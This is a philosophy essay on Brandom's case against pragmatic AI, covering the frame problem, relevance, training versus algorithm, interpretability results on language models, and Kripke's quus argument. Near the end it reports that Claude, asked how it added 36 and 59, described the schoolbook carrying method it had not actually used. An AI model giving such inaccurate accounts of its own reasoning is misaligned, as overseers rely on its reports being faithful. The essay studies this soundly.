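The first premise is hard to deny. Suppose a man says the library is on fire but doesn't expect smoke and still says the reading room is a safe place to sit. We would wonder what he meant, since understanding a claim includes knowing what it commits one to. Brandom adds that this understanding comes in degrees, so someone can update their beliefs badly and still count as a speaker.

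### What stops a match from lighting

The second premise rests on a feature of everyday reasoning that Brandom illustrates with a match. Each row of the table adds one fact to those above it:

| What we learn | What we should conclude |
|---|---|
| Someone strikes a dry, well-made match | It will light |
| The match is in a very strong magnetic field | It won't light |
| It is also inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic fields | It will light |
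| There is no oxygen in the room | It won't light |

The physics is doubtful, but this pattern of inference is familiar. Philosophers call an inference defeasible if its premises support its conclusion but further information can defeat that support without showing that any premise was false. Mathematical proofs aren't defeasible, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

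In *Modality and Normativity*, a later chapter of *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom thinks that when people say the match will light "other things being equal", they are admitting that there are exceptions they haven't listed. The phrase doesn't make the inference safe, he argues, because if it excluded every possible obstacle, they would be saying only that the match will light unless it doesn't.

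The range of counterfactual robustness of an inference is the set of further suppositions under which it would remain good. The inference from "the lioness is hungry" to "nearby prey are in danger" would still be good if it were Tuesday or if she were standing two inches further east, but not if someone had shot her with a tranquillising dart or a plane had crashed on her. A speaker may misjudge some of these cases, but Brandom holds that someone who made no such distinctions could not understand the claim that the lioness is hungry.

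Almost any belief can bear on almost any inference, given suitable other beliefs. This holism means that a new belief might undermine any of the inferences a speaker relies on. She could not test her beliefs one at a time, because whether one matters can depend on another. A magnetic field, for example, matters only if no cage blocks it. Thirty background claims, each true or false, form 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A machine that checked a million combinations a second would need about eighteen minutes. With sixty claims it would need more than 36,000 years, and people have far more than sixty beliefs. Speakers must therefore have some other way to pick out the inferences that a new belief threatens.

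Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, imagines concluding that there are potatoes in the house because he and his wife bought some recently. He gives up this belief when he sees the empty basket, and returns to it when she says she has moved them. Schaefer argues that Brandom's theory can't describe this last step. In that theory, a new commitment can remove an entitlement only by being incompatible with it, and incompatible claims stay incompatible whatever else one learns. If the purchase and the empty basket together rule out potatoes, they still rule them out after his wife has spoken. Schaefer's remedy is roughly that an argument from fuller information can defeat an argument from part of that information, but not the reverse. An automaton could easily apply this rule to a list of arguments, but the rule wouldn't determine which of its beliefs belonged in those arguments.

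### From painted objects to Hamlet

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a difficulty of this kind, which they called the frame problem, while trying to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a red object in a house. One formula gives the object's colour after someone paints it, and another gives its position after someone moves it. Suppose someone paints the object blue and then moves it into the garden. We would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but the formulas imply only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving a thing changes its colour.

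A programmer could add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions don't change most properties, so M actions and N properties would require almost M × N such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't happen. One general rule would be better: an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. But this rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as moving the object into a pot of paint, and classical logic can't express such a rule.

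Researchers therefore developed logics for defeasible reasoning, but these raised new puzzles. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) describes a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. A program that assumes by default that living things stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded must drop one of these assumptions. Unless something in the program favours the second, it may as readily conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait as that Fred died. Several workable solutions now exist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved.

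Philosophers had meanwhile begun using the name "frame problem" for a broader problem. In 1978 Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true to the world while acting in it. In 1983 Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after an action. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it should change its record of where the cup is and leave its record of the teapot alone. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Many programs use what Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, which revises only the records that an action directly affects. This saves a great deal of work, but the program sometimes misses indirect effects, such as the change in the spoon's location.

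Relevance also depends on the task. A robot making tea should notice that it can now fill the cup, whereas one cleaning the cupboard should notice the bare patch of shelf. A programmer could write rules for what matters in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, since recognising the context requires picking out the relevant features of the situation.

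Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Hayes replied that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", as Sperber and Wilson (1996) recall in *Fodor’s Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. Hayes had reason to object to the name, since a logic that handles painted objects correctly may not help a robot select what to process next. But Brandom's argument doesn't depend on the technical problem. He says that engineers worried about how a machine could ignore things, and that this led to a deeper worry about what it should ignore.

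### Fridgeons and the oldest person in Provo

Fodor invented the property of being a "fridgeon" to show how much people can ignore when they update their beliefs. A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. When he switches on his fridge, he therefore turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, including those that make up the floors people walk on. Nobody needs to consider this change when judging whether a floor will bear her weight.

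Brandom adds an example about eye colour. When the oldest inhabitant of Provo, Utah, dies, someone else becomes the oldest. If that person has brown eyes, a brown-eyed man in Lisbon acquires the property of having the same eye colour as the oldest living inhabitant of Provo, but he should still expect to see better with his glasses on.

We can't deal with such properties by giving a machine a list of those that never matter, because, as Brandom points out, for any of them, however silly, we can describe circumstances in which something important would depend on it. Suppose a newspaper offers a prize to everyone whose eyes match those of Provo's oldest inhabitant. The man in Lisbon would then have a reason to read the Provo obituaries. A speaker therefore has to sort the relevant from the irrelevant separately for each inference.

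The third premise is less secure as a claim about every possible language. A very limited language would be enough for pragmatic AI, and it might have only twenty names, ten simple predicates and no way of combining predicates into new ones. Its speakers could say that the well is dry, infer that the goats are thirsty, and ask one another for reasons, but they couldn't define "fridgeon". They could make only 200 simple claims, and a designer might decide in advance which of these bear on which. Schaefer (2011) notes in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom’s Arguments* that AI designers often avoid the frame problem by setting such limits.

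Brandom holds that anything that can talk can form predicates for indefinitely many properties. Yet he identifies the core of language as assertion and inference, and the goatherds seem to have both. He could reply that an algorithm could produce "if" and "not" from abilities the goatherds already have, and that they could soon use these words to construct predicates as odd as Fodor's. But until they do, they don't have to ignore the properties those predicates would describe. If the goatherds are possible, the argument applies to languages like English but doesn't rule out pragmatic AI as Brandom defines it. A defender of AI would probably find this a disappointing victory, since the machine could talk only about goats and wells.

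### Ignoring what one could attend to

A pigeon can't think about the oldest person in Provo. Brandom concludes that it can't ignore that person either, because one can't ignore what one can't attend to. This seems right as a remark about the word "ignore", since a man who is fast asleep isn't ignoring his guests. But if ignoring something just means not considering it when one could have, ignoring may take no special skill. Most people who can understand the definition of a fridgeon had never thought of fridgeons before they read it, and they weren't doing anything to avoid thinking of them.

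It takes skill to attend to something on the rare occasion when it matters. The man in Lisbon can overlook Provo on an ordinary day without any skill, but he needs some to see that an obituary has become important once he has heard about the prize. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about this whole pattern of attending and not attending, which nobody could display towards Provo without language.

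Even so, the premise shows only that nothing could have this ability before it could talk. This means that a designer can't include the ability in the set from which the algorithm starts, but it doesn't rule out the algorithm producing it. Similarly, nobody can decline a gambit without being able to play chess, but chess programs decline gambits by means of arithmetic that has nothing to do with chess. A speaker may likewise need to be able to tell which complex properties matter without needing that ability before she speaks.

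In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers sketches an account on which flexible thought and language would arrive together. He suggests that sentences of natural language combine the outputs of separate, specialised parts of the mind, and that a brain could feasibly carry out the necessary computations. If he is right, our flexibility in thought depends on language, as Brandom believes, but algorithms could still produce it.

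In a footnote, Brandom guards against the charge of begging the question. He says he doesn't assume that no algorithm could make a creature aware of complex properties by giving it words for them, since that is part of what he wants to establish. He does claim that a designer can't treat the ability to ignore irrelevant properties as a starting ability. He also claims that even if an algorithm could produce the ability to form complex predicates, we have "no idea at all" how it could then sort them by their relevance to a particular inference.

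The argument depends heavily on this last claim, that ignoring can't be broken down into simpler abilities. Schaefer finds it unclear why Brandom believes this, and finds little on the point beyond the footnote. Papert's complaint against Dreyfus seems to apply here too, though failing to imagine a suitable algorithm may be enough to justify the pessimism Brandom professes.

### Thinking until it stops paying

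Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed a theory of relevance in communication and thought, had already suggested how ignoring might come from simpler abilities. On their view, a piece of information is more relevant the more it changes one's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. A mind can't compare the relevance of all the available information, because doing so would take more effort than it was worth. But it can begin with whatever is most noticeable, consider it along with whatever comes most readily to mind, and continue for as long as this keeps producing results. To do this, it only has to respond when the effort or the results rise or fall, without calculating either.

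Such a mind wouldn't need to be told about fridgeons. Sperber and Wilson observe that once someone has concluded that every particle is now a fridgeon, nothing further follows, so she would soon turn to something else. But if she learns that some food has been in the fridge, she can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these conclusions lead to others. In the Provo case, the man's eye colour would have new consequences because of the prize. Animals appear to notice what stands out, associate one thing with another and give up when their efforts don't succeed.

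Fodor thought that this sort of proposal assumes what it ought to explain. Even if people consider only what comes readily to mind, we still need to know why the right things come to mind. Sperber and Wilson answer that evolution and learning have shaped our attention and memory so that what comes readily to mind is often worth considering. Seeing a snake, for example, reminds people of what they know about snakes. This answer is an outline, and an engineer would need much more detail to use it.

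They also reject the standard that made the problem look impossible, which requires noticing all the relevant evidence. Suppose you plan to cook osso buco for your grandmother because she likes Italian food, but you have forgotten her remark that nobody can buy good veal any more. You have overlooked relevant evidence in your own memory, as people constantly do. Brandom can hardly demand more of a machine, since he allows that a speaker's ability to tell what is relevant to what may be fallible and incomplete.

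Perini-Santos and Barth are less hopeful. They imagine a group who go to a restaurant for shrimp stew on a friend's birthday and find none left. If the stew is the birthday present, because it is their friend's favourite dish, they should try another restaurant. If their present is to pay the bill, they may as well stay. The right decision depends on how they describe the situation, and the number of possible descriptions is unlimited. Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that no algorithm can choose among them, because a general method would have to consider every possible situation.

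That would be true of a method that always chose correctly. A method that made mistakes, as people do, could leave most situations unconsidered. Perini-Santos and Barth allow at one point that algorithms may guide these choices, although nobody could specify them completely. Such algorithms would be enough for pragmatic AI. They also argue that neural networks still have the problem. Some networks, for instance, learned to recognise elephants by the texture of their skin, and could miss an elephant that appeared only as a silhouette. The example shows that a network can learn to attend to the wrong thing, but experiments are needed to find out how often irrelevant facts mislead a language model.

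### The lioness goes hunting

Schaefer argues that animals also face a kind of open-ended relevance, and takes as his example the lioness that Brandom used as something to reason about. His account draws on work by the cognitive scientists Mark Bickhard and Loren Terveen and treats both perceiving and acting as ways an animal interacts with its surroundings. When the lioness turns her head or puts a paw on the ground, she gets feedback, and she learns which feedback makes it a good time to do something else. For example, detecting a young animal nearby often makes it a good time to pounce.

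This strategy resembles a defeasible inference, since it fails if the young animal is an elephant with its parents beside it. In principle, feedback from anything she does might bear on any of her strategies, so she faces a version of holism. She can also combine simple interactions into more complex ones with no obvious limit. Schaefer's example is a pet dog that has learned that it may not lie on the bed, that nobody will punish it when its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means the owner is back. Each lesson changes the significance of the others.

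Yet the lioness isn't paralysed. While she stalks a zebra, she doesn't consider whether to spin round three times, or whether it matters that the pebble beside her left paw is smaller than the zebra. Schaefer says that she could consider such things, because she would if someone put her in a circus where she had to spin to get food. He sees no important difference between her and an ordinary person who never thinks about fridgeons until a philosophy course requires it. If animals already have some way of coping with open-ended relevance, a designer may include it among the starting abilities.

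Schaefer also argues that the human case looks harder because speakers expect one another to justify what they say. Philosophers therefore tend to assume that speakers must have a good reason for everything they ignore, and since anything might be relevant, it seems that a speaker ought to check everything. Nobody expects this of a lioness, whose biology and past experience determine what she attends to. Schaefer thinks that biology and past experience may determine what we attend to as well. AI-functionalism doesn't require the abilities from which it builds speech to follow principles that a speaker could defend. He notes that on Brandom's own account, people endorse an inference mainly by being disposed to update their beliefs in a certain way, whatever process produces the disposition.

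Brandom could answer that the lioness copes with many considerations, but only of kinds she can sense. Suppose a trainer wires a lamp to Fodor's fridge and rewards her for pouncing only when the lamp is lit. She will learn to respond to the lamp. If someone then removes the bulb, she will have no other way of taking account of the fridge, whereas a person who cared about it could telephone Fodor and ask. Her ability to disregard pebbles would then do little to explain how anyone disregards fridgeons.

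Schaefer anticipates part of this answer. He claims only that animals deal with a closely analogous difficulty, not that they can think about complex properties, and he proposes treating belief updating as a sophisticated extension of what they do. Brandom would say that nobody knows how to make that extension. One reason to expect that it is possible is that animals can also hear and respond to words. A creature that can learn which sounds matter to a hunt might learn which remarks matter to a conversation, with other speakers' objections correcting its mistakes as a missed meal would in hunting. Schaefer grants that he hasn't explained why speakers attend to the things they do, so his reply removes a reason for thinking the task impossible but doesn't show how to carry it out.

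Brandom could also give an answer that doesn't depend on how much animals can sense. A speaker who overlooks the missing oxygen has made a mistake about what follows from what, and others may require her to withdraw her claim, whereas a lioness who overlooks the elephants may be trampled but hasn't broken a commitment. Brandom could say that the designer has to produce this ability to get relevance right or wrong, and that a pattern of attention shaped by biology and conditioning doesn't amount to it. Schaefer can reply that speakers may hold one another to standards even if no standards govern the processes that guide their attention. But he would then have to explain how such processes could give rise to creatures that hold one another to standards.

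Brandom also has to explain how children learn to talk. A newborn can't attend to fridgeons or to the oldest person in Provo, so by his argument it can't ignore them either, yet most children can talk within a few years. If no algorithm takes them from that starting point to speech, something else must, and he thinks it is training.

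## Training as another route to language

Brandom himself points out, as an objection to his argument, that children learn to talk and that our distant ancestors must also have begun to talk at some point. He says that whatever happened in these cases, it wasn't magic. His argument would therefore prove too much if it showed that speech could never develop from abilities that don't involve speech.

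He answers that one set of abilities can lead to another in two ways. An algorithm may combine the first set to produce the second, as in long division. Or a creature that has the first set may acquire the second through practice, even if the second doesn't consist of simpler abilities. He calls this elaboration by training. Suppose that people who can draw realistic horses can also learn to draw human faces, forge signatures and fold origami. We would probably attribute this to good hand-eye coordination. It wouldn't follow that drawing a likeness of a friend consists of simpler abilities that an algorithm could combine.

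The fact that children learn to talk therefore doesn't prove that talk can be decomposed. It doesn't prove the opposite either, but Brandom needs only the first point to answer the objection.

### Showing and telling

The two routes differ in several ways:

| | Algorithmic elaboration | Elaboration by training |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner needs besides the starting abilities | The same few abilities every time, such as linking a new response to a familiar stimulus and changing state | Different abilities in each case, most of them unknown |
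| What we can specify in advance | Everything the learner has to do | The exercises, but not what makes them work |
| Does it depend on the kind of creature? | No | Yes, and on its history and society too |
| How we find out whether it will succeed | By reasoning | By trying |

We can list everything a child needs for long division, but nobody can list what she needs to memorize the alphabet by repetition or get good at catching a ball through practice. A dog may learn to catch a ball in an afternoon but never learn the alphabet.

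In *Discourse as practice*, Kibble remarks that Brandom "falls back on" training where he can't derive an advanced practice by algorithm. Kibble also objects to Brandom's habit of setting a creature's real limits aside as "psychological restrictions". This objection matters most for training, because a creature's limits largely determine whether training will work.

Brandom credits the idea to Wittgenstein's later work. Training can teach people to count, match sounds with letters and follow signposts, and they then go on in new cases as others with the same training do. Explanations can't replace all of this training, since a pupil must already be able to do many things before she can follow an explanation. Training also continues within language. People who can use names for one another learn to use them for rivers, and people who can talk about gold in a tooth learn to talk about a pain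 in one. Some of the old use doesn't carry over, since a dentist can weigh the gold but not the pain, and people have no rule for which parts to keep.

### Teaching a child to add

Brandom describes the basic unit of training as a cycle with four parts: a stimulus, the pupil's response, the trainer's response to that, and a change in how the pupil is disposed to respond. Suppose a teacher writes 7 + 5 and a pupil counts on her fingers from seven, "seven, eight, nine, ten, eleven", and answers 11. The teacher tells her to start counting at eight. Next time she is less likely to count the seven. A course of training consists of many such cycles. Brandom allows that people can also learn without a trainer.

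He says educators have completely solved the problem for addition. They have a flowchart of lessons, tests and exercises that will take any pupil who can count to the point of adding any two numbers, with each test determining which lesson comes next. He has heard that they can do the same for multiplication, but that subtraction remains unsolved and fractions are a mystery. This is surprising, because the procedure for subtracting is about as short as the procedure for adding, so an easy algorithm may be very hard to teach.

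Brandom distinguishes a pedagogic algorithm, which the teacher follows, from an executive algorithm, which the person doing the task follows. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. The teacher's algorithm covers things like what to do when a pupil forgets to carry. So someone can acquire an ability through training and still exercise it by carrying out an algorithm.

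He also describes, without committing himself to it, an egalitarian attitude to education. According to this attitude, we have no right to assume that a complete method for teaching a skill is impossible just because we don't have one. A defender of AI could take the same attitude to the missing algorithm for telling what is relevant to what.

### A network with one weight

A neural network, such as a language model, is a large set of numbers called weights together with instructions for calculating with them, and training consists in changing the weights. A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show the principle. Its task is to predict whether the words "It is raining, so take an" continue with "umbrella" or "apple", and it gives "umbrella" this probability:

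> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

Whenever the next word in the training text is "umbrella", the training program adds 1 − p to the weight. Starting from zero, the first three rounds go like this:

| Round | w | p | Added to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Each round resembles Brandom's cycle. The opening words are the stimulus, the probability is the response, the comparison with the text is the correction, and the new weight is a changed disposition. A real language model has billions of weights, and the training program adjusts them according to how much each contributed to the error. Engineers can't work out from the program alone what the finished network will be able to do, so they have to train it and see.

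Yet the training program is an algorithm, and so is the finished network. Once the weights are fixed, a computer calculates the probabilities of the next word from a text by multiplying, adding and a few other operations. If it then picks a word at random according to those probabilities, we can treat the random numbers as a further input. The network also processes only a limited amount of text at a time, so it has finitely many possible states and is therefore an automaton, though nobody could write out its table.

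### If a trained network talked

Suppose that some network of this kind can talk, whether or not any present one can. It would seem to meet both conditions of pragmatic AI, because an algorithm would have combined arithmetical abilities into the ability to talk, and a pocket calculator can have such arithmetical abilities without being able to talk.

Brandom could say that this network got its abilities by training or that it got them by algorithm, and either answer causes him trouble. If it got them by training, then training can produce an automaton that talks, and the fact that children learn by training doesn't distinguish them from automata. If it got them by algorithm, because a program specified every step of the procedure, then an algorithm has led from nonlinguistic abilities to language, despite his pessimism about that route.

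The finished network is the greater difficulty for Brandom. To talk, it would have to tell relevant considerations from irrelevant ones at least as well as the least competent speaker does, and it would do so by running an algorithm, however its weights were set. If it succeeded, Brandom could no longer doubt that an algorithm can produce talk. People might still not be automata, since a child's ability could lack a decomposition even if the network's had one.

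### Having a program and having an explanation

He could reply that a program may exist without explaining anything. The steps of long division show how to divide using multiplication and subtraction. But a clerk with a printout of a network's weights could, given enough time, reproduce all its remarks without learning how arithmetic produces conversation.

This reply is worth taking seriously, because without it pragmatic AI might be true for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a computer could simulate the physics of a woman's brain and body closely enough to produce everything she would say. The simulation would consist of arithmetic, so if it talked, it would also meet both conditions, but we would have learned nothing about talking. To explain knowing-that by knowing-how, as Brandom wants, pragmatic AI needs intermediate steps that people can follow.

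If we add this as a third condition, a talking network wouldn't be enough to establish pragmatic AI. But adding the condition also weakens Brandom's case against pragmatic AI, since an algorithm that nobody understood would still be a counterexample to his pessimism about relevance.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have found some steps that people can follow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had apparently reached its answer by first identifying the state, much as a person might.

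The model's method for addition was less like the one taught in school. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. Other papers, including *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), also report methods of arithmetic that aren't taught in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", and one of the neurons it describes favours answers from 250 to 259.

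A search for a familiar step can seem to succeed even when the step isn't there. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, includes a search for the step of carrying the one. The researchers ran a model on one sum, inserted part of its internal state from another sum, and checked whether the answer changed as if a carry had appeared or disappeared. At first they seemed to have found the carry, but in the sums they had chosen, the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, so they had probably found the tens digit instead. The search failed completely on random sums, where the two didn't always change together.

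These results suggest that a network's abilities can have readable parts that differ from the ones we would guess, but they don't yet come close to a readable account of a conversation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues follow the steps in a "replacement model", which they train to imitate parts of the original in a more interpretable way. Some of those steps may not occur in the original. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that people need hours to understand the result for a few dozen words.

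A readable step may also presuppose the ability we want to explain. If we explain the answer "Austin" by saying that the model recognises that the question concerns Texas, we have used an ability that perhaps only a speaker could have. The model's multiplications are simple enough to satisfy Brandom's condition, but listing them explains little. A good explanation would have to show how they produce that recognition.

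### Whose abilities are they?

A different reply is that the arithmetical steps aren't abilities of the speaker. Brandom thinks that he doesn't wiggle his finger by doing something else. Muscle fibres contract when he does it, but contracting a particular fibre isn't something he can do. Similarly, a language model might get a long multiplication wrong in conversation even though the computer running it performed billions of multiplications correctly to produce that answer. In long division, by contrast, the child who divides also does the multiplying.

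If the computer does the multiplying and the model does the talking, nobody has combined a speaker's simpler abilities into speech. But we could also say that the computer does both, since it can multiply no matter which program it runs and can talk when it runs this one. Schaefer adds that AI-functionalism doesn't require the basic abilities to resemble anything we could do deliberately. Neither do Brandom's conditions, which require only that something that can't talk could have each ability.

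The reply is more convincing about human beings. Even if a program could reproduce the behaviour of every neuron in a speaker's brain, it wouldn't follow that she talks by exercising simpler abilities. Similarly, muscle fibres contract when she wiggles her finger, but she doesn't wiggle it by exercising an ability to contract them.

### Learning from people who already talk

One might also object that a language model doesn't acquire language from nonlinguistic abilities, because it learns from text that speakers wrote. If engineers ran the same training program on records of chess games, they would get a network that produced chess moves. The training program is therefore not enough to produce talk, and much of what the network can do comes from the text.

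Children also learn from speakers, and we don't conclude that a child's remarks really belong to her parents. Pragmatic AI concerns what the finished speaker's abilities consist of, regardless of how it acquired them. A machine that forwards questions to human experts fails because every answer depends on the experts' ability to talk. A trained network can keep producing answers without further help from the people who wrote its training text.

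The network may still need people after its training. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models only propose moves in the exchange of reasons, and that human beings determine what standing those moves have. If so, the supposition that the network talks would be false. This objection would apply however the network had acquired its abilities.

The objection about text does show that we can't learn from language models how language began, because the first speakers had nobody to learn from. Brandom's notion of training covers learning without a trainer, but he doesn't say what course of experience could have led creatures without language to develop one.

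### What training leaves unsaid

Perini-Santos and Barth find that machine learning closely resembles the kind of training Brandom had in mind. A network can pick up connections too weak and too numerous for a programmer to write down. For example, one feature of a situation might raise the chance of another by only 1.3 per cent. A network that has seen many variations on two friends meeting in a bar may therefore handle more of them than any set of rules would. But Perini-Santos and Barth deny that this solves the frame problem.

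Perini-Santos and Barth nevertheless conclude that neural networks don't fit Brandom's framework. The abilities a network exercises during training stay the same whatever text it learns from, while the abilities it ends up with depend on the text, so the latter can't be a rearrangement of the former. A theorist also can't identify the resulting algorithms by inspecting the weights, and has to run the network and study what it does. They think Brandom's theory requires a vocabulary that specifies what the training and the trained ability have in common, and they conclude that there is none.

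They are right that the training program doesn't contain the finished ability in another arrangement. Brandom could accept this, since he introduced training for abilities that don't come from rearranging earlier ones. But it doesn't follow that no vocabulary can specify what the finished network does. The weights and the instructions for using them specify it completely in terms a computer can carry out, though people lack a specification they can understand.

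For some purposes a much less complete account will do. Perini-Santos and Barth compare Brandom's project in *Making It Explicit* with explainable AI, the attempt to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. If a network rejects a woman's job application, she needs to know which factors made a difference, such as her degree or her sex, so that she can challenge the decision. A full description of the algorithm wouldn't help her. People give each other reasons of this sort all the time without knowing how their brains work.

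Perini-Santos and Barth acknowledge that the comparison has limits. In conversation people explain themselves in words they already understand, whereas a specialist has to choose a method for explaining a network, and the result may be vague. An analysis might show that a network relied on the area around the teeth to classify a face as a young adult's, without showing whether the colour of the teeth or the shape of the smile mattered. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also separates giving reasons from having a transparent mechanism. He argues that the complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent a system from being a rational agent, provided it can give and ask for reasons.

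Even for a simple sum, a good reason for accepting the answer can differ from a description of the mechanism that produced it. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The model had not computed the sum that way, but the explanation was still a good reason to accept that the sum is 95, and anyone who doubted the answer could check it step by step.

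## Whether causal roles can make a use correct or mistaken

An automaton's table specifies only what the machine will do. If one table leads to 95 for 36 + 59 and another leads to 85 by omitting the carry, each machine follows its own table perfectly, even though checking the sum step by step shows that 95 is right and 85 is wrong. People who use concepts, by contrast, are subject to a standard that their behaviour may fail to meet. A child who points at a cow at dusk and says "horse" has made a mistake, even if anyone who knew her eyesight could have predicted that she would say it.

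Many philosophers find this objection to AI-functionalism deeper than the frame problem. A machine that solved the frame problem would say what a sensible speaker says, but we could still ask what made its words correct rather than just similar to ours. This question arises twice for reports of belief, because both the report and the belief can be mistaken. If a machine says that Ann believes the library is on fire, the machine is wrong if she doesn't believe that, and Ann is wrong if she does but there is no fire.

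### A machine that adds

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the objection its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). As Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, he imagines someone who has so far added only numbers below 57. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she meant addition, and not a function called "quus":

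> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

We can ask the same question about a machine. Suppose a device with number keys, a "+" key and a display falls from the sky. People try it on numbers below 57, and it always displays the sum. Then someone enters 68 + 57.

| Display | If the machine computes plus | If the machine computes quus |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | It is working | It is faulty |
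| 5 | It is faulty | It is working |

Whichever number appears, we can't tell from the display alone whether the machine is broken.

Programmers meet less artificial cases. A computer that stores a number in eight binary digits can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so when it adds 200 and 100 it may store 44, which is 300 − 256. This is a serious error in a program that counts a shop's stock, but a program that computes a checksum, a number that helps to detect damaged data, may rely on the same behaviour of the chip.

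A machine that adds two numbers digit by digit from the right has to remember only whether to carry, so its table needs just two states for numbers of any length. Finding those two states inside a device might seem enough to show that it is an adder.

Kripke discussed the relation between tables and devices in "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", an address that the Saul Kripke Center dates to 23 August 1984. Burgess (2016) explains it in *Kripke on Functionalism*, working from a transcript. Part of the address explained why finite automata can add but can't multiply. To square a 1 followed by many zeros, a machine that works from right to left must print twice that many zeros before it prints the 1. With enough zeros it will lose count, as it did with long runs of "a"s.

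Kripke's main point applies to addition as well. A table is abstract, and every physical device realises its table imperfectly. Gears wear out, chips overheat, and no device will last long enough to add two numbers with a trillion trillion digits. So what the device would do doesn't match addition in every case. Saying that it would give the sum if nothing went wrong presupposes what the device is supposed to do, since something has gone wrong only if the device isn't doing that. Burgess concludes that a device malfunctions only relative to a program it is taken to implement. Suppose that a contact inside our machine opens whenever someone enters a number above 56. This is a fault if the machine is for computing plus, but an essential part of the machine if it is for computing quus.

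Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the resulting circle. We have to idealise a machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, but idealising it requires already knowing the function.

We can escape the circle for an ordinary calculator by asking what the manufacturer intended. This is not always simple, since different users may want different things from the same machine. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, leaves open which of them decides what it computes. No manufacturer designed the human brain, so Ruth Millikan and other philosophers appeal to natural selection instead, and explain what a mental state is about by what such states did for our ancestors. Burgess denies that evolution gives organs purposes. On his view, a Darwinian can say that the heart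 pumps blood but not that it is for pumping blood. Even if he is wrong about hearts, our ancestors dealt only with fairly small numbers, and a deviant function could agree with addition for all of those.

Kripke's argument gives no reason to think that people are better off than automata. A person can tell us that she is adding, but we would still have to ask what makes her word "adding" stand for addition. If the argument succeeds, the causes at work in a brain don't settle what anyone means. Someone who is sure that people mean addition must then find what else settles it, and can ask whether a machine could have that too.

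### Attempts to break the circle

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that a minor and natural addition to the standard account of computing avoids the circularity. For instance, we might list a device's operating conditions in purely physical terms, such as a battery above three volts and a temperature below sixty degrees. We could then say that the device computes addition if it would give the sum while those conditions held. The list doesn't mention addition, so the definition isn't circular.

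A list of this kind is good enough for predicting what the device will do, but it doesn't settle what counts as a fault. The machine from the sky is an adder if its list includes the requirement that the contact stay closed, and it computes quus if the list leaves the contact out. Both lists are in physical terms, and there is no physical reason to choose one over the other.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers Putnam's later, broader objection that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. He argues that a system must meet strong conditions to implement any particular automaton. If so, most objects aren't adding machines, just as the bucket of water wasn't a parity detector. But a broken adder and a machine that correctly computes quus may be the same object with the same causes and effects, so these conditions are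 unlikely to distinguish them.

Another reply draws on David Lewis's later view that some distinctions are built into nature and don't depend on human interests. On this view, addition is a more natural function than quus, so our answers pick out addition even though they are imperfect. Burgess, who finds the idea incredible, compares it to cutting a diamond, where a clumsy tap can still split the crystal along one of its planes. The eight-digit chip raises a further difficulty. Arithmetic that starts again from zero after 255 is as orderly as a clock that starts again after twelve, and ordinary addition doesn't seem more natural than it. Naturalness might therefore rule out quus without settling whether 44 was an error.

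Burgess also doubts that the argument carries over from machine tables to Lewis's functionalism, which defines beliefs by platitudes about their causes and effects. But the two do seem connected, because those platitudes describe what people typically do, and "typically" can mean either what happens most often or what happens when all is well. In the first sense, a mistake that most people make is part of the belief's role, so it is hard to see how it could be a mistake. In the second sense, we need to know what counts as all being well, which is the question Kripke raised.

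### Reasons and causes

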